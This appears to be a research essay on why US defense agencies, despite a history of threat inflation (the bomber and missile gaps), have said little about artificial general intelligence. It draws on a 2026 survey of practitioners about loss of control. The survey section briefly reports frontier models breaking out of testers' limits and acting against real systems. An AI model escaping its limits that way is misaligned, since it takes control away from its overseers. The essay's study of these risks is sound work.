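# Why defense agencies known for exaggerating threats have not raised the alarm about artificial general intelligence

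## The question and its terms

Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for talk that makes a danger seem greater than it is. Much of the writing on it concerns the United States, where both parties have long used fear to win support for policy, as Rosenberg observes in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (2025). According to this literature, military services and intelligence agencies regularly inflate threats because their budgets depend on there being something to defend against. In 1948, for example, the Truman administration wanted Congress to pay for a long confrontation with the Soviet Union. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, sent a cable warning that war in Europe could come with "dramatic suddenness". Clay admitted years later that superiors had asked for the cable, and nothing in Moscow's posture at the time pointed to war. *High Anxiety*,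 a study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes this episode and many others.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, looks like an ideal threat for defense agencies to exaggerate. It would be powerful, outsiders can hardly check claims about it, and China may build it first. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND urged the US government to take the threat seriously and asked what officials would do if a company announced a model equal to a million elite programmers (The Washington Times, 2025). Yet the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, has mostly treated AI as something to adopt quickly. Its leaders wrote in a January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the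 Future of National Security*, 2026). Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intend.

So three claims, each plausible alone, sit badly together:

- Defense agencies exaggerate threats that could bring them money or missions.
- AGI is a threat that could bring them money or missions.
- Defense agencies have not exaggerated the danger of AGI, and may have understated it.

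The claim that defense agencies exaggerate threats may be too sweeping. Perhaps they do so only under certain conditions, since even an enormous danger may not bring any particular agency a bigger budget. Benjamin Friedman, a defense scholar who wrote a chapter on threat inflation for the Cato Institute, argues that agencies promote threats that suit their way of working and leave alone those that would force them to change it. To explain their silence about AGI this way, someone must also show that AGI is a threat of the second kind.

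Another possible answer is that the agencies have raised the alarm, but about other threats, such as China or hackers with AI tools. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 lends this some support. Its Section 1535, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces in full, orders senior Pentagon officials to form a committee on advanced AI, to study any pursuit of AGI by adversaries and to prepare defenses against its use. But Congress also told the committee to examine how humans could override such systems, so lawmakers were not thinking only of rivals.

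A small or speculative risk would not by itself explain the agencies' silence, because officials can exaggerate any danger that their audience will believe. Around 1960 John F. Kennedy and other politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor when the United States was actually ahead. Anyone who explains the silence by the size of the risk must therefore also argue either that people do not find warnings about AGI convincing, or that officials who have exaggerated other threats are being honest about this one.

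### Threat inflation, AGI and loss of control

Friedman defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, whether or not the speaker lies. In the chapter's example, a friend warns a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches and tells stories of heli-skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but the friend has still misled the skier by leaving out how unlikely an avalanche is on that hill. The definition most scholars cite, from Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), is an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". "Attempt" suggests a purpose, while Friedman's definition also covers officials who sincerely believe the exaggeration. This makes his definition easier to apply, since motives are hard to establish from outside.

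An institution raises the AGI alarm when it publicly warns that AGI is near and gravely dangerous in order to win action, authority or money. The warning may still be entirely correct, since an agency can benefit from a warning without exaggerating the threat.

AGI has no settled definition, and Congress has legislated on it without one. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (July 2025) would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Section 1535 grew out of that bill. Lawmakers renamed the panel the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, kept AGI among its duties and dropped the definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition instead, under which a machine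 must match people at any task. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, let the contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) choose their own definitions. Those contributors, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, mostly meant a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range, with some autonomy.

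These differences matter for the question of alarm because a system could pass the Senate's test years before it passed IBM's. Two officials might then agree about what every existing machine can do but disagree about whether AGI is close.

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines, as Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly recount in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). In American government documents, however, the term now also covers ordinary AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). As Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence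 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order gives the new term the old legal meaning of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. Software that forecasts demand for spare parts would qualify. A Pentagon memo about "Super Intelligence" is therefore no sign that its writer fears machines smarter than people, and counting uses of the phrase to measure official alarm would show a jump in late 2026 caused by the change in terminology.

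Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot promptly stop or reverse. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly describe it as a hypothetical state that begins when the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo unwanted outcomes. They borrow the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, the AI system undermines human control, intentionally or not. In the passive form, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, as might happen in an army that had automated so many decisions that no one could take them back. Some definitions are much looser. A September 2025 Senate bill on evaluating AI risks counted systems that merely work beyond their intended scope, which would include many ordinary malfunctions.

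Misuse is a separate matter because a person still directs the AI, as when a hostile government uses it to break into a power grid or a terrorist uses it to design a pathogen.

### What officials believe, what institutions say, what they spend

People who argue about whether the Pentagon "takes AGI seriously" often mix up three kinds of evidence. Interviews, memoirs and confidential surveys are evidence of what officials believe. Strategies, testimony to Congress, public threat assessments and press conferences show what institutions say, and budgets show what they spend.

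Official statements and private beliefs can differ in either direction. Clay's cable officially stated a fear that the evidence did not support. Conversely, an official may privately expect AGI within a few years but work for an agency that has never published anything about it. The foreword to the survey of national security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describes a "gap between judgment and action" on advanced AI.

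Spending is the easiest of the three to misread, because a budget document may put the adoption of AI and protection against its dangers under the same heading. The Pentagon can spend billions of dollars on the first and nothing on the second. Buying a model to sort satellite images is adoption, while paying a team to find out whether the model would resist being switched off is protection against loss of control.

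Agencies that say nothing in public may say a good deal in private, and outsiders cannot rule this out. The deputy secretary of defense must report the steering committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. That will provide a partial check, though the law permits a classified annex. Until then, the claim that defense institutions have not raised the alarm applies only to their public statements, not to what their staff think or what their classified papers contain.

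### Inflated or underweighted compared with what

Calling a warning inflated, or a danger underweighted, means comparing it with some estimate of the true danger. Thrall and Cramer's definition refers to a disinterested analysis but doesn't specify where to find one. For old threats, hindsight can provide the estimate. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom *High Anxiety* quotes, wrote that Soviet archives had revealed no serious plans for unprovoked aggression against Western Europe, so historians can now compare the fears of 1948 with that evidence. Hindsight also reveals threats that were underestimated, as in the slow European response to Hitler. It can't provide an estimate for AGI, because there is no historical record to consult.

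Independent experts, the obvious substitute, disagree about how dangerous AGI is. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the race to AGI already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and risks ending in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. The political scientist James Fearon thinks the worst cases may be overstated, because nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to one another's weapons even with AGI. He does worry that it could help small groups get weapons of mass destruction. The Pentagon's quiet looks negligent if Brundage is right, while Fearon's view implies that it is sensible to stay quiet about an AGI that could win a nuclear war, but not about AI-assisted biological weapons.

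Strictly disinterested analysis is scarce elsewhere too. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which build the most capable models, know the technology best, but they also have the most to gain or lose from what governments believe about it. An agency's own assessment cannot settle whether that agency is biased. Even the survey of practitioners had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also hosts a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that building it is safe. Such ties do not make the research wrong.

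In the same survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was and how much risk society should accept. Most of those who gave both figures put the risk at or above their own limit. These answers can help show whether institutions speak about AGI with less urgency than people who have worked in them think it deserves, though they cannot establish how dangerous AGI is. That comparison is useful even while experts disagree, but any claim that the risk is "underweighted" must specify whose stated estimate it is relative to.

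The other half of the claim is easier to test, because an agency that has hardly mentioned a danger cannot have exaggerated it, whatever the true risk is.

### Who does what in American defense

Since September 2025 the Pentagon has also used the name Department of War. The name is secondary, and statutes, contracts and court filings must still refer to the Department of Defense, as the Military.com article *The Department of War?* (2025) explains.

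The membership list in Section 1535 shows roughly how the Pentagon is organized. The co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense, a civilian, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the body of senior officers that advises the president. The list continues with the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. These services recruit, train and equip the forces, and military careers advance or stall within them. It is the combatant commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command and Cyber Command, that direct wars, using forces that the services supply. The list names no combatant commander, although the committee has to consider how advanced AI would affect them.

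The department has civilian offices as well as a uniformed side. Under secretaries handle acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes and coordinates the department's use of AI.

Some intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. A June 2026 executive order gave the NSA final authority to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models" under a classified testing process, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm. Its AI Security Center is also responsible for writing guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare, a national security law website. Friedman expects threat assessments from the CIA, which is outside the Pentagon, to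 be more accurate than those of military intelligence because accuracy is the CIA's mission, but thinks they still tend to favor the views of the agencies most concerned with a given threat. The director of national intelligence oversees all the intelligence agencies and now also leads the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Task Force, as Giella notes.

Congress controls the Pentagon's budget and can create offices or order studies that the Pentagon never requested. Section 1535 is one example. Another provision of the same act, according to the Congressional Research Service, requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Friedman says members of the defense committees mostly want bases and contracts for their districts. When they challenge the executive's account of a threat, they usually do so because they find it too mild.

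Four barriers could keep anyone in this system from championing AGI as a threat. The threat may lack an owner, meaning a service or agency with the authority, staff and career interest to take it on. It may lack a budget line, a named item in the defense budget that pays for one activity and that someone has an interest in defending. Because private companies build the technology, the Pentagon may have less to command and less to ask Congress for. Finally, AGI's dangers may not fit any organization's core mission, the task that its leaders believe defines the organization and that they have built its careers, training and budget around.

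## When agencies exaggerate threats and when they stay silent

All four barriers depend on an assumption about what agencies want. An agency that simply wanted the largest possible budget would hardly care whether AGI suited its core mission, and its silence would be difficult to explain. "Alarums and Excursions", Benjamin Friedman's chapter for the Cato Institute, starts from a narrower view of agencies' goals, but much of its argument is about the country they defend and the voters who pay for its defense.

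### Why exaggeration pays

Friedman argues that geography, wealth and nuclear weapons protect the United States so well that a foreign policy mistake rarely endangers anyone at home. Even the unsuccessful war in Iraq meant little more to most Americans than slightly higher taxes or debt, whereas a century ago a European state that misjudged its enemies could lose its independence. American leaders can therefore pursue ambitious policies abroad with little risk at home. They present those policies as protection because no other justification wins as much public support.

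Voters rarely check whether a threat is real, because checking takes effort and one person's opinion will hardly change the policy. Economists call this rational ignorance. People do inform themselves when a policy could harm them personally. Men who faced the draft during the Vietnam War, for example, learned more about the war and opposed it more often.

Even voters who wanted to check an agency's claims about a threat would have trouble. Hardly anyone outside government can count foreign missiles or find out what militants are doing in a remote part of Pakistan. The agency that warns of a threat often also runs the sensors, classifies the results and offers the remedy. Sometimes it withholds information from the rest of the government too. In 1976, for example, the Navy would not release its data on anti-submarine warfare even to the CIA. Officers also enjoy prestige, because they have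 expertise that few civilians share and have accepted personal danger. Contradicting them is awkward unless other officers do it first.

Political scientists call the alliance of military services, congressional committees and contractors the "iron triangle". The services issue most of the warnings, through testimony, reports, leaks and research they fund. Committee members repeat those warnings and seldom attack the ones that justify spending in a colleague's district. Contractors say little about danger in public because their financial interest is obvious. They sponsor studies and spread subcontracts around the country, and Friedman thinks the resulting jobs sway members far more than campaign donations do. Les Aspin, a congressman who later became secretary of defense, wrote that these separate decisions have "the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one".

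A president could contradict the agencies but usually has better uses for the time and political capital. Once a president has signed a defense budget, the easiest way to justify it is to repeat the agencies' arguments.

The military services have little reason to correct one another's exaggerations. By custom, each service's share of defense spending has stayed about the same since the Kennedy administration, so a service does better by helping the total grow than by undermining another service. If the shares were not fixed this way, the Air Force would have a reason to object when the Army exaggerated an enemy to get more soldiers, because the money might come out of the Air Force's budget.

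### Why public debate does not correct it

Many scholars expect democratic debate to expose bad arguments for war eventually. Voters suffer the consequences of war, so they have reason to listen to criticism from the press, independent experts and opposition parties. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked why debate failed to do this in 2002 and 2003, when the Bush administration persuaded most Americans that Iraq threatened them directly.

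Part of his answer is control of information. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration released part of a secret intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons but withheld forty caveats and dissents. Presidents also have more credibility on foreign policy than their critics, whatever the evidence, and after the September 11 attacks people were less inclined to doubt warnings. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October, but none questioned the administration's claims about Saddam Hussein's intentions or his supposed nuclear program.

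Kaufmann focuses mostly on how the administration changed the question. For a decade, experts and politicians had debated whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region, and a settled majority thought it could. The administration asked instead whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans at home. People who had agreed about containment disagreed about this, and enough of them changed sides to create a new majority. Kaufmann draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that when voters face three or more options and care about more than one issue, no system of majority rule can reliably combine their preferences into a single collective preference. A politician who is losing on one issue can therefore sometimes win by making another issue dominant. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003.

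Iraq only loosely fits a theory about agencies, however, because the exaggeration came from elected leaders and their appointees, who wanted public support for a war. The intelligence estimate judged an unprovoked Iraqi attack unlikely, and analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency repeatedly warned that the administration's exile sources were unreliable. Scholars also dispute the causes. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), an article in *Security Studies*, rejects both presidential power and public fear as explanations.

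One spectacular success is also little evidence of how often such campaigns work. Friedman thinks they usually fail, and that failure mostly leads to louder warnings. Cramer (2002), in *National security panics*, counts only three times in the twentieth century when exaggeration panicked the American public, with peaks in 1950, 1960 and 1980. The public therefore often fails to react even when officials try hard to frighten it. With AGI, the question is why the agencies have hardly tried.

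### Who gains and who pays

How a country reacts to a danger depends, in Friedman's theory, less on the total harm than on who would gain from a response and who would pay for it. A group with a lot at stake will organize, hire experts and lobby. Millions of people who each stand to lose a few dollars will not. This gives four cases:

| | A few people bear the costs | Many people share the costs |
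|---|---|---|
| **A few people get the benefits** | Controversy, then a balanced response | Expensive and aggressive policy |
| **Many people share the benefits** | Little response | Indifference |

Most weapons programs belong in the top right corner. A new bomber brings contracts to particular companies and towns, while its cost is spread across the public through general taxation or debt, so many people publicize the threat and few question it. In the top left corner, both sides have reason to fight. When health campaigners try to ban smoking in bars, for instance, bar owners organize against them, and each side has an incentive to expose the other's exaggerations. In the bottom left corner, only those who stand to lose fight, and in the bottom right corner, nobody does.

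The table classifies responses to a danger, so AGI can appear in it more than once. If the response to Chinese AGI is to buy more American AI, a few suppliers gain and taxpayers share the cost. Strict limits on development to prevent loss of control would protect everyone a little and cost a few companies a great deal. Friedman's theory would therefore predict that agencies raise plenty of alarm about China and very little about loss of control.

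The scheme is easy to abuse, because anyone who already knows how a country reacted can describe the costs and benefits to match. Friedman counts moral conviction as well as money. Cuban exiles dominate American policy toward Cuba because they care about it more than anyone else does. By the same reasoning, a small, determined group frightened by AGI could count as a concentrated interest, which would change the prediction from "little response" to "controversy". To test the theory, a researcher has to specify who gains and who loses before looking at the outcome.

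### Which threats an agency chooses

The table concerns national policy. Friedman explains why a particular agency promotes one threat and ignores another by looking at how organizations develop. A new agency survives by reliably doing what its creators wanted. It trains specialists, gives them standard procedures and promotes those who do the central job best, until those people run the agency. Friedman calls the resulting set of tasks and routines the agency's doctrine.

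As part of his rule about which threats agencies promote, Friedman writes, "Agencies will not hype threats that seem to require doctrinal innovation." His reasoning is that a new kind of threat may call for different specialists, who would then have a claim to the top jobs. The present leaders would have to push themselves and their protégés aside and risk a mission that Congress already pays for.

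The better a threat suits an agency's doctrine, the more the agency exaggerates it. This tendency is strongest in large organizations with a single clear purpose, such as the Air Force. A small agency has fewer allies in Congress and industry to repeat its warnings, and an agency with several purposes may not want the attention. The Coast Guard, for example, might hesitate to promote the threat of terrorism if counterterrorism would take it away from patrolling harbors. The rule also implies that warnings will outlast the danger. When an enemy weakens, the people whose careers depend on it remain, and they may warn more loudly as their positions become less secure.

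The rule needs a measure of "fit" that is independent of what agencies say, or it will merely redescribe their statements. It would help to know in advance whether existing units could handle the threat, who would be promoted for handling it and whose budget would pay. The Air Force came to give the loudest warnings about Soviet missiles, although bomber pilots dominated it in the 1950s and might have been expected to ignore a weapon without a pilot. Missiles could strike the same Soviet targets as bombers, under the same command, so a threat can apparently fit a service's doctrine even when the equipment does not suit its culture.

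### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955 the Soviet Union displayed its new long-range bomber, the Bison, at an air show in Moscow. It seems to have had only ten, which flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred that there might be 40 in all, since some aircraft are always out of service. Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the planes passed six times and the Americans extrapolated from 60. Either way, fears of a "bomber gap" in the Soviet Union's favor spread. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, has since revived the phrase for AI.

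American intelligence overstated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 Bison heavy bombers and kept about 100 of another heavy bomber, the Bear, in service. In 1956 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, held three months of alarming hearings. That July, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. According to a history of the aircraft on the C&E Museum's website, the photographs allowed the White House to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers.

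The Air Force stood to gain from the bomber gap, but that does not show it distorted the numbers. The CIA history treats the overestimate as a mistake by the intelligence community as a whole, working from very poor evidence. The missile gap is a better test of whether agencies distorted estimates in their own interest, because they wrote down competing figures.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In February 1960 American agencies still largely agreed on how many Soviet ICBMs to expect. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records that they expected 140 to 200 to be ready on launchers by the middle of 1961, and that all of them thought more than 200 unlikely. By August they had split over three projections for 1963, which appear with their backers in the State Department's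 *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the matching figures for 1961.

Satellite photographs then transformed the evidence. In September 1961 most of the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, over the Air Force's objection, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). That was still too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four, and an October 1963 estimate from the State Department also found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers. By then newer missiles had brought the total to between 105 and 120, not counting the test range.

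| Soviet ICBM launchers | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, estimated in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, estimated in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, estimated in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, estimated in September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Most other agencies, estimated in September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later figure | 4 | 105–120 |

The Air Force's estimate for 1963 was too high by a factor of about six, the CIA's by between three and four, and the Army and Navy's by a little under two. The Army's intelligence chief pointed out that analysts had found no deployed missiles and argued that they should treat this as evidence. His Air Force counterpart reasoned from Soviet ambitions, because he believed the Kremlin wanted enough missiles to impose its will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. Evidence also supported the low figure. In April 1960, a working group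 with members from all three services, the CIA and the NSA had reported that the Soviet test site at Tyuratam was the only place with operational ICBMs, according to a recollection that the Defense Department has released.

Several groups stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and its Strategic Air Command proposed building as many as 10,000, according to Progressive Hub's *Sober assessment of hypersonic missile dangers needed not hyperbole*, an advocacy piece. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara settled on 1,200, even though the gap had vanished by then and his own analysts thought fewer would be enough. Thomas Lanphier, a representative of General Dynamics, which built the Atlas missile, went with Symington to tell CIA director Allen Dulles about Soviet missile tests that Dulles had not heard of. The CIA investigated and found no sign of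 them. The alarm also suited Democrats who hoped to be president, as the Arms Control Association points out in *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

The Army had the opposite interest, since money for Air Force missiles might come at its expense, and the services did not yet receive steady shares of the budget. The Air Force and Army figures fit these incentives closely, but the Navy's position is harder to explain. The Navy was about to deploy missiles on submarines, and a large Soviet force that could destroy American air bases would have been an excellent argument for them. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet its intelligence chief favored a figure between the CIA's and the Air Force's. The CIA had no weapons program to protect and was still badly wrong. Self-interest may help to explain why the Air Force's estimate was the highest and the Army's among the lowest, but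 it does not explain why all the estimates were too high.

### Whether agencies want bigger budgets

The Air Force wanted both the money and the mission, so the missile gap cannot show which mattered more. With AGI, an agency might be able to get money only by accepting a mission it does not want.

The economist William Niskanen, a former Pentagon analyst, made the classic case for money as the motive in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials try to maximize their agency's budget because salary, power and reputation tend to grow with it. In his model, the legislature knows roughly what the agency's work is worth but not what it costs, and it has no other supplier. The agency can therefore offer a package of work at a total price that the legislature can only accept or refuse.

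Suppose the legislature would pay B = aQ − bQ² for an amount of work Q, while the work costs C = cQ + dQ². The last unit is worth what it costs when a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, so the efficient amount is (a − c) / [2(b + d)]. A budget-maximizing agency expands until its budget only just covers its costs (B = C), which happens at (a − c) / (b + d), twice the efficient amount. (If the legislature's willingness to pay peaks before that point, the agency stops at the peak.) Exaggerating a threat raises a, because a frightened legislature values defense more, and the budget rises with it.

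An agency of this kind would welcome AGI as one more reason to ask for money. But the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that executives often care less about money than about autonomy, meaning control over their own work without rivals or outside interference. They avoid tasks that differ sharply from their main one or would earn them enemies. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years, although the work would have brought it agents and money, partly because he feared that it would corrupt his staff. Friedman cites the same case, saying that the Drug Enforcement Administration exists because the FBI was reluctant to chase drug criminals.

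Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the staff of the National Security Council, found similar behavior in the armed forces. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) he wrote that the dominant group in each organization has an idea of the organization's "essence", meaning the missions and capabilities it ought to have. Career officials fight hardest for those and may be indifferent to others. Air Force officers cared about combat flying and gave low priority to transporting the Army's troops. Halperin also thought officials would often rather have a smaller budget with more control than a larger budget with less.

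These examples show that agencies sometimes turn down work and money. They don't show how often, because Wilson and Halperin picked cases that illustrated the point, and an agency that refuses one task may be expanding another. Niskanen himself later moved partway toward their view. He came to think that officials maximize their discretionary budget, the money left after they have done the minimum that the legislature expects. A new task with its own staff, strict rules and a high chance of public failure may increase the total budget without adding any money that the leaders can spend as they like.

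The prospect of more money is therefore not enough to explain how an agency responds to AGI. A program to put AI into existing aircraft or headquarters pays for things a service already values. An office to guard against loss of control of AI would also have a budget, but its job would include delaying other programs, and its leaders would be blamed if a dangerous system got through. Unless Congress added funds, the office's money would also have to come out of other budgets. Under Niskanen's original model, an agency has reason to seek either program, whereas Wilson and Halperin would expect most services to want only the first. This reluctance need not last, since the Pentagon eventually created a command for cyber threats.

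### Exaggeration or honest mistake

People can also overestimate a danger simply because they misread the evidence, even when they have no interest in exaggerating it. Thrall and Cramer's volume compares four competing kinds of explanation. Realists point to a country's position among other powers, students of domestic politics to interest groups and institutions, psychologists to errors of perception, and constructivists to shared ideas about who the enemy is. Friedman combines the realist and domestic explanations and disagrees mainly with the scholars who emphasize perception.

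Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* lists "biased analysis" among the causes of the missile gap, along with Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of Soviet tests. Howard Stoertz, who helped write the estimates at the CIA, knew some of the Air Force officers fairly well and believed that most were sincere, as he explained in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting). He said that an officer from Strategic Air Command thought any sensible great power would build a large intercontinental force, and so expected the Soviet Union to build one. When Soviet testing paused, the Air Force concluded that deployment was about to begin, while Stoertz and his colleagues concluded that the program was running slowly. But he also thought that the Air Force held on to its estimate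 for too long.

Friedman suspects that scholars are too quick to explain exaggerated threats as misperception. That explanation makes scholars useful, since a government that misperceives threats needs better analysts, and the remedies it suggests offend no powerful organization. It also overlooks dishonesty, which politicians naturally conceal. These are reasons to be wary of the explanation's popularity among scholars, but they don't show what happened in any particular case.

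Kaufmann offers four signs that a warning is inflated and not just cautious:

- It goes beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- It assumes the worst on several questions that have little to do with one another.
- It holds reassuring evidence to a higher standard than alarming evidence.
- Its reasoning is circular, as when officials used Iraq's supposed weapons to prove its hostile intentions and its intentions to prove that it had the weapons.

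The Bush administration's case against Iraq had all four. The administration also kept contrary intelligence secret while publishing the intelligence that supported its case, which is strong evidence of intent.

The Air Force's record is more ambiguous. In 1960 and 1961 it gave the most alarming answer to question after question, including the number of missiles, their quality, the number of bombers and the purpose of Soviet strategy. But these questions were related, because someone who sincerely believed that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority would have given the same answers. The Air Force also argued for its high figures in top-secret documents, in front of colleagues who could see the same evidence. That makes a purely public deception unlikely, although secret estimates influenced budgets too. When satellite photographs arrived, it cut its forecast for 1963 from 700 launchers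 to about 250, still at least twice what most other agencies expected. According to Stoertz's interview, it later argued that Soviet launchers might look like anything and that hundreds could be hidden, which almost no photograph could have disproved. The most likely explanation seems to be that the Air Force sincerely believed something that also served its interests, which still counts as threat inflation under Friedman's definition.

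The Team B exercise shows the risk of inferring motives from the direction of an error. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts review the agency's estimates of Soviet strength, after critics accused it of having underestimated Soviet missile deployments for years. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly misjudged Soviet power and intentions. It estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. The Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff later found that nearly all of the panel's criticisms were wrong and that its specific corrections always made the threat look larger. Pipes maintained that the panel had been right on the main point, that Soviet planners aimed to win a nuclear war, not only deter one. The panel had no weapons program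 to protect, but its members had been chosen from people who already held a pessimistic view of the Soviet Union. Shared beliefs can therefore produce one-sided errors even when no agency's budget is at stake.

The two accounts also lead to different expectations about silence. If officials have said little about AGI because they do not see the danger, better evidence should make them speak up, whoever stands to benefit. If interests are keeping them quiet, some may privately accept the danger but say nothing in public until an office exists that would gain from a warning.

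## What defense institutions and their officials have said about AGI

Officials seldom publish their private disagreements with their agency, so the best evidence of what they believe about AGI is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, released in September 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between April 30 and July 15. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and nearly half of that group had served in the Pentagon. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

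### What practitioners believe

The researchers defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, a stricter test than the Senate's "most cognitive tasks".

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median best guess 2032; 80 percent expect it by 2035 |
| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
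| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent; most gave a lower figure |
| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept? | 35 percent said less than 1 percent; 26 percent said 5 percent or more; 24 percent were too uncertain to say |

Respondents broadly agreed that AGI is coming soon but disagreed sharply about control, with answers clustered at both ends of the scale. The question's wording may explain some of the disagreement. In July and August 2026, just after the survey closed, several frontier models broke out of the limits their testers had set and acted against real computer systems. One respondent might count such an episode as AI operating outside human control, while another might reserve the phrase for a permanent loss of control. The much lower figures for mass death suggest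 that many respondents had something short of catastrophe in mind.

Only 56 of the survey's respondents gave a concrete answer both on the likelihood of a catastrophe and on how much risk society should accept. About 25 of them put the likelihood in a higher range than their own limit, and another nine put it in the same range. These two groups make up 61 percent of the 56 but less than a third of all respondents. Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner nonetheless write in the foreword of "a majority of respondents". *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a median estimate of one in three does not support that.

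When the researchers asked for the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72 percent of respondents named misuse by adversaries and 51 percent named automated disinformation. Only 39 percent named people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which is close to passive loss of control. Officials who talk in public mostly about what enemies will do with AI may therefore be giving their honest opinion.

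Respondents had little faith in the government's readiness. Asked for the biggest gaps in defenses against AI threats, 59 percent named speed of response and 48 percent named laws and regulations. In written answers, several said there is no procedure for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control, and that the government cannot test AI systems without relying on the companies that sell them. One wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered a separate section on that field. None of them was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. A few respondents disagreed. One complained that leaders had focused too much on risk, and others thought AGI was a useless concept for making policy.

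These answers probably overstate how worried the defense establishment is as a whole. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, and 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who think AI unimportant were less likely to be invited or to spend 40 minutes on the questions. The Future of Life Institute was also both a funder of the work and a partner in it. The survey therefore can't establish what a typical colonel thinks, but it does show that dozens of people with long government careers expect AGI soon and take loss of control seriously, which makes simple ignorance a poor explanation for official silence. It is less clear how many of them are still in office, because the 87 percent figure combines current and former officials.

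### What the Pentagon has said

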